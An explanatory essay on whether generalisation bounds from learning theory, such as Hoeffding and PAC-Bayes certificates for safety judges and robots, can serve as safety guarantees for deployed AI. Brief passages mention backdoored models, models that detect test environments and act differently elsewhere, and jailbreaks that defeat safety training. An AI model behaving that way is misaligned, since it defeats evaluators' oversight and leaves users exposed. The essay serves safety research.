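# Can generalisation bounds from learning theory serve as safety guarantees for deployed AI?

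## What a generalisation bound promises and what a safety guarantee needs

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a machine-learning system's error on new data, calculated from its error on a sample. Such bounds are central to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works. They appeal to people who worry about AI safety because each bound is proved, and the proof requires no knowledge of what the data look like. The proof does assume that the new data come from the same source as the sample, and that each kind of case is as common as it was when the sample was taken. Deployed systems rarely meet that condition for long, and researchers disagree about whether a bound can still count as a safety guarantee.

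In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers prove an AI system safe relative to a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its environment. When Skalse (2024) announced the paper under the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, Vinayak Pathak replied that he was not quite convinced, because a proof that assumes a world model leaves open what happens when the real world deviates from it (*All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*). Ideally, he wanted something closer to learning theory, where a guarantee holds for any data distribution as long as the distribution stays the same between training and testing. He added that he might have misunderstood the term, and that a world model might just be the set of assumptions behind a proof, in which case learning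 theory has one too.

Skalse partly agreed, answering that one could in a sense think of the assumption that inputs are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) as a very simple world model. But he and his co-authors had something much more detailed in mind, because the more useful safety requirements call for some description of the physics around the system, and possibly of the people. So both men accept that a guarantee rests on an assumption about the world. Pathak prefers to assume that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, without describing it, while Skalse prefers to describe the environment, though that description may be wrong.

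### Distribution, loss and risk

In learning theory, a *distribution* specifies how probable each combination of input and correct label or outcome is. For a chatbot, the inputs are prompts, and the distribution covers how often people ask about tax returns and how often about overdoses. Nobody can write such a distribution down, but developers can sample from it. The standard assumption is that the samples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), which means that no example carries information about another and all come from the same distribution. Ordinary data collection easily violates both conditions. Ten thousand prompts from fifty heavy users are not independent, since each user has habits, and prompts from the summer holidays have a different distribution from prompts in exam season.

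*Loss* is a score for a single output, running here from 0 for a fine answer to 1 for a failure. *Risk* is the expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) ]

where h is the model, X an input, Y the correct output and ℓ the loss. Since the distribution is unknown, so is R(h). Its stand-in is the *empirical risk* R̂(h), the average loss over the n examples in the sample. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate these terms with a model that predicts a disease from a medical record with two biological markers in it. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the risk is simply the share of all patients whom the model would misdiagnose. They confine their monograph to what they call in-distribution generalisation, where the new patients resemble the old ones in demographics, attend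 the same hospital and go through the same protocol. Much of the classical theory has the same limit.

### Hoeffding's bound for one fixed model

The simplest generalisation bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Take one model that somebody fixed before looking at the sample, and call the sample the certification sample, since it serves only to compute the bound. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats exactly this case. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

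R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The order of the conditions matters more than the formula. The distribution comes first, and because the theorem holds for every distribution, the developer doesn't need to know anything about the particular one involved. The model comes second and must not depend on the sample. Someone then draws the sample, n i.i.d. examples from that distribution, and the probability 1 − δ refers only to this draw. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample and set δ to 0.05, on average at least 950 would get a true statement, and the rest would get a false one with no way of telling. The final part is the claim that the risk, which is an average over the distribution that supplied the sample, is at most the sample error plus a margin.

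"For every distribution" means that the theorem makes a separate statement about each distribution. It does not mean "for every input" or "whatever happens after release", and none of the statements covers a move from one distribution to another. Pathak worded this point carefully, and people who cite learning theory in support of a deployed product should be equally careful.

Each assumption enters the proof at a clear point. The lecture notes *Lecture 7* bound the expected value of an exponential of the error instead of the error itself, a method Herman Chernoff used in 1952 for binary variables. Because the examples are independent, the expectation of a product splits into a product of expectations, one per example. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8), where s is a free parameter. The best choice of s then gives a probability of at most e^(−2nε²) that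 the sample error falls short of the risk by ε or more. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin.

The argument uses the assumption of identical distribution without any algebra. As the textbook points out, the sampled examples come from the same distribution as any future ones, so the model's losses on sampled and future examples also share a distribution. Without that assumption, the inequality still holds, but it limits the model's average loss under the old conditions, which may not matter to anyone using the system now.

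### Why choosing a model costs extra

Everything so far applies to a single model fixed in advance. Training instead searches a huge class of models for one that does well on the data in hand, and the larger the class, the more of its members will do well by luck. Suppose a developer has M candidates and reports the one with the lowest sample error. Hoeffding's bound can fail for each candidate with probability δ, so the probability that it fails for at least one of them can be as high as Mδ. To keep that probability within δ, the developer must apply the bound to each candidate at level δ/M, which widens the margin to √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). The new term, ln M, accounts for the complexity of the class.

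With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, going from one candidate model to a thousand raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which most people would accept. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a class of 2^16,000,000,000 possible models, for which the same formula gives a margin of about 745. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, learning theorists call this bound vacuous.

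The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the members of a class can label in every possible way, measures the richness of a class better than counting its models does, but it does not make the bound useful here. In another exchange on the forum, Jesse Hoogland told Pathak that bounds over a whole class fail for modern networks, which can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly, and Pathak agreed that the theory is famously bad at explaining modern machine learning. PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the penalty for richness by making it depend on how far the learned model departs from a prior that the developer fixed before seeing the data.

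A developer can also avoid this penalty entirely by certifying the finished model on fresh examples that played no part in training or selection. M is then 1 again, however large the network. But a developer who retrains after a failed test and tries again on the same examples is choosing among models once more, so M rises above 1.

### An example with 10,000 prompts

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's traffic and graders judge 20 of the answers harmful. The sample error is 0.2 per cent. At δ = 0.05 the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or 0.0122, so Hoeffding's upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 1.4 per cent, almost all of it margin. The margin is this large because the inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary much more from answer to answer than a failure that occurs twice in a thousand. Its formula does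 not take into account how rare the failures are.

When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of failures in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so one can calculate exactly the highest true failure rate at which a count of 20 or fewer would still have a 5 per cent chance, which is about 0.29 per cent. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) credits this method to a 2005 tutorial by Langford, and several well-known looser bounds are approximations of it. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial limit whenever losses are 0 or 1. The choice of limit matters even more when a sample of n tests contains no failures. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) notes that Hoeffding's limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and tighter limits in proportion to 1/n, so the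 tighter limits require far fewer tests to show that a failure is rare.

So the developer can report, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 3 harmful answers per thousand, without assuming anything about what people ask chatbots. But the bound covers only the harm that graders recognise, so if they overlook a third of the harmful answers, those answers are left out. It also applies to only one model. A new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation), another round of fine-tuning or access to a search engine gives a different h, for which nobody has drawn a sample. And because the bound is on an average, it doesn't show where the failures lie. Twenty failures scattered over every topic give the same 0.29 per cent as twenty about the same medicine.

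### Three ways for a distribution to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the sample was drawn from and the distribution in deployment. It takes three basic forms, depending on which part of the distribution changes.

The inputs can change while the right output for each stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a camera system that learned to spot pedestrians in summer may have to spot them in snow, in pictures unlike any it has processed before. Covariate shift can also occur when familiar inputs become more or less common. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts in the chatbot sample were about drug doses, and that these produced 15 of the 20 harmful answers. A pharmacy chain then puts the chatbot on its website, and dose questions rise from 1 per cent of traffic to 20 per cent. If the chatbot fails on each kind of question as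 often as it did in the sample, its overall failure rate rises from 0.2 per cent to about 3 per cent. That is more than twice Hoeffding's limit and ten times the exact one, though both limits were correct for the traffic that the developer sampled.

Label shift occurs when the frequency of the labels changes but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. In flu season, for example, more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu causes the same cough and fever. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 10 per cent of flu cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other patients. Its overall error rate is about 1.2 per cent when 2 per cent of patients have flu, and rises to 3.7 per cent when 30 per cent do.

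The relation between input and correct output can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election, even though the question is the same. A chatbot that learned the old answer and can't look up the new one will keep giving the old one.

Real changes often shift both the inputs and what they mean. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the lower blood-oxygen levels of people in high-altitude cities as an example of a shift. The inputs differ from those at sea level, and their meaning probably does too, since a level that would worry a doctor on the coast can be normal for someone who lives at 3,600 metres.

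Deployment itself causes some shifts. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which is evidence of a low failure rate on similar roads. But they point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them. Even careful sampling before deployment could not have captured this behaviour, because it did not yet exist.

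### What safety requires beyond an average

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes its definition of safety from engineering. A system becomes safer when both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes severe enough to count as harms are reduced. Risk is the expected loss, which can be calculated when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The paper criticises standard machine learning for minimising risk without accounting for epistemic uncertainty. A similar criticism applies to generalisation bounds, because the only ignorance they allow for is ignorance about a distribution that someone can sample from.

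The gap is widest where harm depends on what an output does in the world. Hoeffding's bound limits the average of a score on outputs, while a safety specification, which states precisely which effects of a system are acceptable, usually concerns outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations and argue that checking the latter requires a world model. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation. The same recommendation to take ibuprofen is sound for most adults but dangerous for some people with kidney disease.

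The loss in a generalisation bound doesn't have to be limited to what a grader can see on a screen. A developer could follow up on users, record who was harmed, and use that record as the loss, and the theorem would still hold. This works well for frequent, mild and quickly visible harms, and hospitals and carmakers already keep such records. But for severe harms, the developer would have to wait for the injuries that the guarantee was supposed to prevent, and for slow ones, they would have to wait years, by which time the distribution may well have shifted.

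A related difficulty is that a count of failures gives the same weight to everything graders mark as harmful, however severe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, asks for bounds that connect an attacker's influence to the severity of the resulting failure, on a scale from a typo in a hospital discharge note to recommending a hundredfold overdose. One could weight the loss accordingly, so that the overdose scores 1 and the typo a tiny fraction. The theorem still holds, but its margin is now measured in overdoses. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 0.012 per answer, so even if the graders found no errors, Hoeffding's bound would still allow fatal answers to up to 1.2% of prompts. An exact bound on a separate count of the worst failures is much tighter, though still too loose for a product with millions of users.

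Risk is an average per input, but people use a system over weeks or years, so failures accumulate. A service with a million prompts a day and a risk limit of 0.29 per cent could still give 2,900 harmful answers daily. Errors also accumulate when a system carries out long tasks by itself. If each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 per cent, independently of the rest, a task of 200 steps has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a system meets only finitely many cases, and when there are few, the failure rate over them can be far above the risk. If a clinic uses a model with a true risk of 0.3 per cent on 50 patients, there is a 14 per cent chance of at least one failure, and a single failure among 50 is a rate of 2 per cent.

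The system may also change while it runs. AISI says that safety guarantees from initial training are moot if they no longer hold after a week of interaction with users, which is a concern for any model that keeps a memory or continues to learn. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and say we should assume distribution shift will occur, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

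A safety guarantee must constrain a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody sampled, which is the most obvious thing an average fails to do. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that even a perfectly representative sample can leave large regions of the input space empty, because inputs there are improbable. In those regions the model's behaviour depends entirely on its inductive bias, the preferences built into the learning method. This matters little to a bound on the average while such inputs stay rare, but they stop being rare when somebody is looking for them. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release and that users found ways around its precautions within a day. They also mention two cases in which the danger lies in the system itself: a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without its trigger, and a model that recognises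 features peculiar to the test environment and behaves differently elsewhere. AISI concludes that safety arguments based on average-case behaviour do not provide high assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states.

Suppose one particular phrasing always makes a chatbot produce something catastrophic, and ordinary users hit on it once in ten million prompts. It adds one ten-millionth to the average risk per prompt. But an attacker who discovers it can send it a thousand times in a morning, and the average then has no bearing on what the chatbot does for that person. A certification sample of 10,000 random prompts would miss the phrasing 99.9 per cent of the time, and the chatbot would then receive the same certificate as one without the flaw.

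## The case for certificates that assume only a fixed distribution

A developer who certifies a system with a generalisation bound doesn't need a theory of the world in which the system will work. This is what attracts Pathak to learning theory, and roboticists have developed the argument in more detail. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) consider a drone that must fly through unfamiliar places. An engineer could try to specify the probability of every possible arrangement of obstacles, but the researchers call this unrealistic. She could hand-code an emergency manoeuvre that always works, such as stopping, but this may make the drone extremely cautious. Or she could assume that obstacles always stand far apart, but this is rarely true of real places and doesn't help a robot arm that picks up objects. Majumdar and his co-authors assume only that environments come from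 some distribution and that they have a sample from it.

The distribution may also contain attacks. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify language models that check whether other models' answers are safe. They point out that the i.i.d. condition concerns only how the sample relates to deployment and does not restrict what the distribution contains. One of their datasets consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. If 3 per cent of a chatbot's traffic is hostile, about 3 per cent of a random sample is hostile too, and the bound covers hostile prompts in that proportion. This only partly answers the worry about attackers, because the bound covers the attacks a system already receives, at their current rate, but not new kinds of attack developed later.

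Finally, a certificate is a number with a stated confidence. A regulator can compare it with a threshold, and a sceptic who has the model and the labelled sample can recompute it. The number must still be low enough to be useful, and for a long time certificates for neural networks guaranteed nothing better than an error rate of at most 100 per cent.

### How bounds for neural networks became informative

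Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among all the models that training could produce is hopeless for a network with a billion parameters, but the shares don't have to be equal. The developer can give each model h the share P(h)δ, as long as the weights P(h) add up to no more than 1 and nobody changes them after seeing the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, the resulting bound, which *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) calls a classic, is

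R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every model at once. The weights assigned to the models form the prior, and the more weight the prior gives to the model that training produces, the smaller the penalty. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but never invalidates it.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a developer who reports a probability distribution Q over models and draws one at random for each prediction. David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q equals the prior P and grows as Q moves its weight to models that have low probability under P. When Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)).

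Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an earlier kind of bound, based on VC dimension, was vacuous even for a network with only 72 units in its first layer. Dziugaite and Roy started from an ordinarily trained network and looked for a wide region of parameter settings around it in which the average training error stayed low. A wide region needs less precision to describe than a single point, so its divergence from the prior is smaller. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the error were between 16 and 22 per cent.

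They also reported that a bound from held-out data, examples kept back from training, was consistently around 3 per cent. That comparison did not trouble them much, because they were trying to explain why large networks generalise even though the same networks can fit random labels. It should be more troubling to a developer who wants a certificate.

Bounds for language models came later. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) list three obstacles: the words in a text are not independent of each other, the usual loss has no upper limit, and language models have orders of magnitude more parameters than image classifiers. They avoided the first by bounding the loss on whole documents instead of single tokens (words or parts of words).

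The second obstacle is that the usual loss, the number of bits a model needs to encode the next token, is infinite if the model gives the true token a probability of zero. Mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing fixes this. If a fraction α of the probability is split equally among all V tokens in the vocabulary, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α). For 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, that is about 19 bits. The bound then applies, with its margin multiplied by the width of the range of possible losses.

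For the third, they trained the model so that a short list of numbers determines all its weights, and measured complexity by the length of the compressed list. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* extended the approach to larger models.

Such a bound does not yet certify safety, because next-token loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the text contains instructions for making a nerve agent, a model lowers its loss by predicting them accurately. A guarantee of low loss on new documents is therefore partly a guarantee that the model will predict harmful ones well. A safety certificate based on the same mathematics needs a loss that measures harm.

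### Certifying a judge by the length of its adaptor

Lamb and colleagues do this for judges, which are models that classify an answer to a prompt as safe or unsafe. Developers already use judges to block or escalate a chatbot's answers before they are sent. The loss is 1 when the judge's verdict differs from the human label and 0 when it agrees, so the risk is the share of wrong verdicts.

The judge in their set-up starts as an existing guardrail model, already trained to recognise unsafe content. A developer then fine-tunes it to her own definition of unsafe. She keeps the model's billions of weights frozen and trains an adaptor, a small set of extra numbers that modify the model. The prior can depend on the frozen model, because that model existed before anyone drew the certification sample. The bound's penalty for using the data therefore applies only to the choice of adaptor.

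To put a figure on that penalty, Lamb and colleagues round the adaptor's numbers to a few bits each, compress the result, and count the bits in the file. A file of |h| bits receives a prior weight of about 2^(−|h|), so each bit adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the penalty. Short files are rare, which is why they can have large weights without the total exceeding 1. The file must also state its own length, so that a decoder knows where it ends, and with that included the penalty is

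K(h) = ( |h| + ⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂|h|⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 ) · ln 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The certificate is the largest error rate R(h) that satisfies

kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( K(h) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n

with δ = 0.05 throughout. Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how badly a true error rate of p fits an observed rate of q. The right-hand side is the amount of misfit that the bound tolerates. It grows with the length of the adaptor's file and shrinks with n, the number of labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues calculate the certificate in another form, which comes from work by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, but they show that the two forms give the same value. Inverting the kl in this way uses the data better than adding a square-root margin does, especially when errors are few, and on average it lowered their certificates by about 1.5 percentage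 points.

The theorem holds however the adaptor was produced. The developer can train it in the ordinary way on the same examples she later uses to compute the certificate. She can also try several settings and keep the best one, provided she adds the bits that record her choice (ten bits for a thousand settings).

The experiments used five guardrail models and four public datasets. The models were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Egida contains jailbreak attempts with answers from ten open-weight models, while the OpenAI Moderation set has only user prompts. In Aegis 2.0 the judge assesses the prompt and answer together, and in BeaverTails it assesses only the answer. The adaptors ranged from standard LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, to the paper's own LoRA-GT, which trains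 between one and four numbers per layer and stores a single scaling factor for the whole model.

Standard LoRA gave a vacuous bound in every case. One of the adaptors for the smaller Llama Guard took up nearly 2 million bits after compression, which is more than six bits for each of the 300,567 training examples in BeaverTails. At that size, even a judge that made no mistakes on the sample would have a certified error of about 99 per cent. LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The ranges below cover the five guardrail models, and test error was measured on separate examples after compression.

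| Dataset | Certification examples | LoRA, test error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are tight, often within a percentage point or so of the measured error. This is a considerable achievement, because a few years earlier the theory gave only vacuous bounds for such models. But the certified judges are less accurate than standard LoRA judges, which have no useful certificate. Their error rates are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on BeaverTails and 3 to 9 points higher on the jailbreaks in Egida. Lamb and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the restricted form of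 the adaptor, which has too few adjustable parameters, and a smaller part to rounding.

They also certified the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of harm and the actual label. This matters to a developer who blocks an answer only when the probability exceeds some threshold. The LoRA-GT certificates on BeaverTails were between 0.129 and 0.160, compared with a score of 0.25 for a judge that always answers 50 per cent.

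### What 80 bits cost

The smallest adaptor for the larger Llama Guard, for example, takes up 80 bits, as much as ten letters of plain text. LoRA-GT trains one number for each of the model's 32 layers. Each number is rounded to −1, 0 or 1, which takes two bits to store, and a single 16-bit factor scales them all, so the total is 32 × 2 + 16 = 80 bits. With a separate scaling factor for every layer, it would be 576.

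Stating the length of the file takes another 11 bits, bringing the total to 91 bits, so K(h) = 91 × 0.693 = 63.1, ignoring the few extra bits for a compression flag, the random seed and the choice of settings. With Egida's 792 examples, the confidence term ln((2 + √1584)/0.05) is 6.7, and the right-hand side of the bound is 69.8/792, or 0.088. If the judge makes no mistakes on the sample, then kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), and the certified error is 1 − e^(−0.088), about 8.4 per cent. With BeaverTails' 300,567 examples, the same calculation gives 0.024 per cent.

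So even a perfect score and an adaptor of 80 bits cannot bring the certificate below 8 per cent on a dataset of Egida's size. The effect is larger for a judge that errs. A sample error of 14 per cent on 792 examples gives a certificate of about 32 per cent, which is why the Egida certificates are so much higher than the measured errors. The penalty is small on BeaverTails, where a sample error of 16 per cent gives a certificate of about 16.8 per cent. The BeaverTails certificates are far above 0.024 per cent because the judges disagree with the human labels about one time in six, and a better theorem would not reduce that disagreement.

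Across the LoRA-GT adaptors, rounding each number to two bits raised the sample error by 6.5 percentage points on average, while rounding to four bits raised it by 0.4. On the two small datasets, two bits still gave the lower certificate because the file was shorter. On Aegis and BeaverTails, four bits usually gave the lower certificate, because these datasets have so many examples that each extra bit adds little to it.

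The calculation also assumes that the guardrail model was not trained on the certification sample. Training it on similar data is fine, and even desirable. The four datasets are public, and although Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any of them having been part of the guardrails' training data, outsiders cannot confirm this. A company can avoid the problem by labelling fresh examples from its own traffic.

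### The comparison with a held-out test

Certifying the finished judge on labelled examples kept out of training would be much simpler, and the certificate would not depend on the adaptor's length. Lamb and colleagues compare the two methods in an appendix. They hold out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the training data and use the same kl inversion, with ln(1/δ)/n on the right-hand side, where n is now the number of held-out examples.

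When very little data was held out, the PAC-Bayes certificate was lower than the held-out test's on every dataset, by as much as 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. This is expected, since 0.1 per cent of Egida is less than one example. The held-out test gave the lower figure once about 10 per cent of the data was held out on those two datasets (roughly 80 and 130 examples), and about 1 per cent on Aegis (roughly 290). On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

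The formulas explain why the crossover comes so early. Under the simplified count above, the right-hand side for the 80-bit adaptor on Egida is 0.088. A held-out test reaches the same value with ln(20)/0.088 ≈ 34 examples. If the judge has the same error rate on both samples, 34 held-out examples therefore support as strong a certificate as 792 training examples. In the experiments the developer needed more held-out examples than this, probably in part because judges tend to do worse on examples they haven't trained on.

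A held-out test also works for any adaptor, which is an advantage where accuracy matters. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters and a standard LoRA adaptor had an error of 14.1 per cent on the 33,396 test examples. The held-out formula gives an upper bound below 15 per cent, even after correcting for the selection of the best of several settings. This is lower than the best PAC-Bayes certificate on the dataset, 16.9 per cent, which is for a less accurate judge. The PAC-Bayes bound for the more accurate judge is vacuous.

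Choosing adaptors by their certificates can also mean choosing worse ones. On the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues picked the LoRA-GT setting once by the lowest certificate and once by the lowest error on a 10 per cent validation split. On Egida, choosing by certificate gave the shortest adaptor, with a certified error of 39.4 per cent and a test error of 20.4 per cent. Choosing by validation error gave a longer adaptor, with a certified error of 56.8 per cent but a test error of only 16.8 per cent. Averaged over the four datasets, the difference in test error was small, with 21.7 per cent for the certificate's choices and 20.9 per cent for validation's.

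Lamb and colleagues defend their method by saying that labelled safety data are often scarce, so a developer may not want to take any out of training, and that a held-out test doesn't show why some judges generalise better than others. An adaptor of a thousand bits and one of a million get the same certificate if they make the same number of mistakes on that test. Wanting to know why judges generalise is a good reason for a scientist to prefer PAC-Bayes, but a buyer doesn't need to know. Scarcity is a good reason when a developer has only a few hundred examples and every one improves the model. Otherwise a held-out test is usually the better way to certify a judge. This doesn't weaken the broader case for fixed-distribution certificates, since a held-out test also gives one and rests on the same assumption about where future data come from.

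### Robots in new environments

Majumdar and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes bounds to a more concrete outcome, whether a robot crashes. They treat a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles, as one example. The model is the robot's policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into movements, and the loss is 1 if the robot crashes at any point during the run. A bound on the average loss is therefore a bound on the share of new environments in which the robot crashes. Errors that accumulate within a run don't undermine the bound, because the loss covers the whole run.

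In one experiment, a simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The developers fixed 50 policies in advance, and the algorithm set how often to use each. With 100 training environments, the certified upper bound on the crash rate was 17.8 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. It fell to 12.1 per cent with 1,000 environments and 9.6 per cent with 10,000. The true rate, estimated from 100,000 further simulated environments, was between 8 and 9 per cent in each case.

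As with the judges, the better system for the vehicle had the worse certificate, in this case because training had more flexibility. When Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten parameters freely, instead of choosing from the 50 ready-made policies, the actual success rate with 100 environments rose from 91.3 to 92.5 per cent, but the guaranteed rate fell from 82.2 to 77.6 per cent.

In a harder task, a robot arm guided by a neural network had to grasp unfamiliar objects. Using 2,000 simulated objects gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6 per cent on new ones. Another experiment tested a policy on a small drone that can hover or fly like an aeroplane. Training on 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed collision-free rate of 88.6 per cent, and the real drone got through 18 of 20 trials in a netted test area.

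The result is encouraging, but 20 trials are few. Two failures in 20 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28 per cent. The certificate was also for simulated environments, and the theorem does not cover the step from there to the net. Although the method needs no description of the distribution of environments, it assumes that one can compute how the robot would fare in each one, which for a drone requires a simulator with the right dynamics and sensors. Majumdar and colleagues note that running every trial on the real robot removes the need for a simulator, and suggest this for tasks such as grasping, where a failure does no damage. Where failure is dangerous, the method still needs the simulator, which is a small world model.

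Most PAC-Bayes bounds also limit only the average over a random choice of policy. This is awkward for anyone who has to approve a particular robot, because its policy could be worse than the average. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by using a prior that gives positive weight to every adaptor that can be written as a file, and they certify the one that the developer deploys. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use a bound that holds for a single policy drawn from the trained distribution. They wanted this guarantee so that they could watch for violations of it as a sign that the environment had changed. Covering a single policy makes the confidence term larger. With 1,000 environments and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is at least 10 percentage points, against about 6.6 for the bound on the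 average.

### What the certificates leave out

Lamb and colleagues say their result does not cover "a change to the distribution itself." They include in this any change to the prompts people send, the model that answers them, its system prompt, or its text-generation settings. For a fixed adaptor, a new certificate then takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. That pass takes little compute, but the labels are expensive, and the developer has no certificate until she has them.

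The condition is strict, which limits where the published figures apply. All the answers in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and those in Aegis come from Mistral-7B. A certificate of 17 per cent on BeaverTails applies to a judge reading Alpaca's answers, and a developer can't use it for a newer chatbot. The Egida certificate applies to the mixture of ten models that produced its answers. Lamb and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to any one of the ten alone, because the judge might do well on nine and badly on the other.

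Even when the distribution is fixed, what a certificate guarantees depends on the choice of loss. The certified error treats approving a harmful answer and blocking a harmless one as equally bad. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 answers from a chatbot are harmful. A certified error of 17 per cent permits 1,700 wrong verdicts, so the judge could approve every answer, including all 200 harmful ones, and its error of 2 per cent would still be well within the certificate.

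Within the theory, a developer can do better than this by setting the loss to 1 only when a harmful answer gets through. The bound then limits the share of all traffic that is both harmful and approved. To bound the fraction of harmful answers that the judge misses, she can compute the certificate from the harmful examples alone, since these are an i.i.d. sample from the distribution of harmful answers, though a smaller one. If half of Egida's 792 examples were harmful, an 80-bit adaptor that caught every one of them would have a certified miss rate of about 16 per cent.

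## The case for guarantees based on a world model

The certificates for judges and robots rest on sampled and scored cases. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about consequences that nobody has observed, including those of actions no system has taken. Their approach needs a description of the world, so it gives up the main attraction of learning theory, which doesn't need one. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification within the model and produces evidence others can audit. For an AI that designs drugs, the world model would describe how molecules act in the body, the specification would limit their toxicity, and the verifier would have to show that every molecule the AI releases stays under the limit.

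Under this definition, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The verifier must produce a quantitative result. The strongest result is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. Weaker ones are an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing time grows. A proof for every input would guarantee far more than Hoeffding's bound does, but it would hold only for the world as modelled.

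The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check it or its individual outputs. This can be practical because checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding one. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme that grew out of these ideas, gives the example of Lyapunov functions. Such a function assigns a number to each state of a machine, rather like the height of a ball in a bowl, and if the number falls at every step, the machine must settle down. An untrusted AI can search for the function, and a small trusted program can then check that the number always falls.

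### Why tests fall short

Dalrymple and colleagues value tests that find faults a developer can fix. They object to relying on tests that find nothing, because an attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

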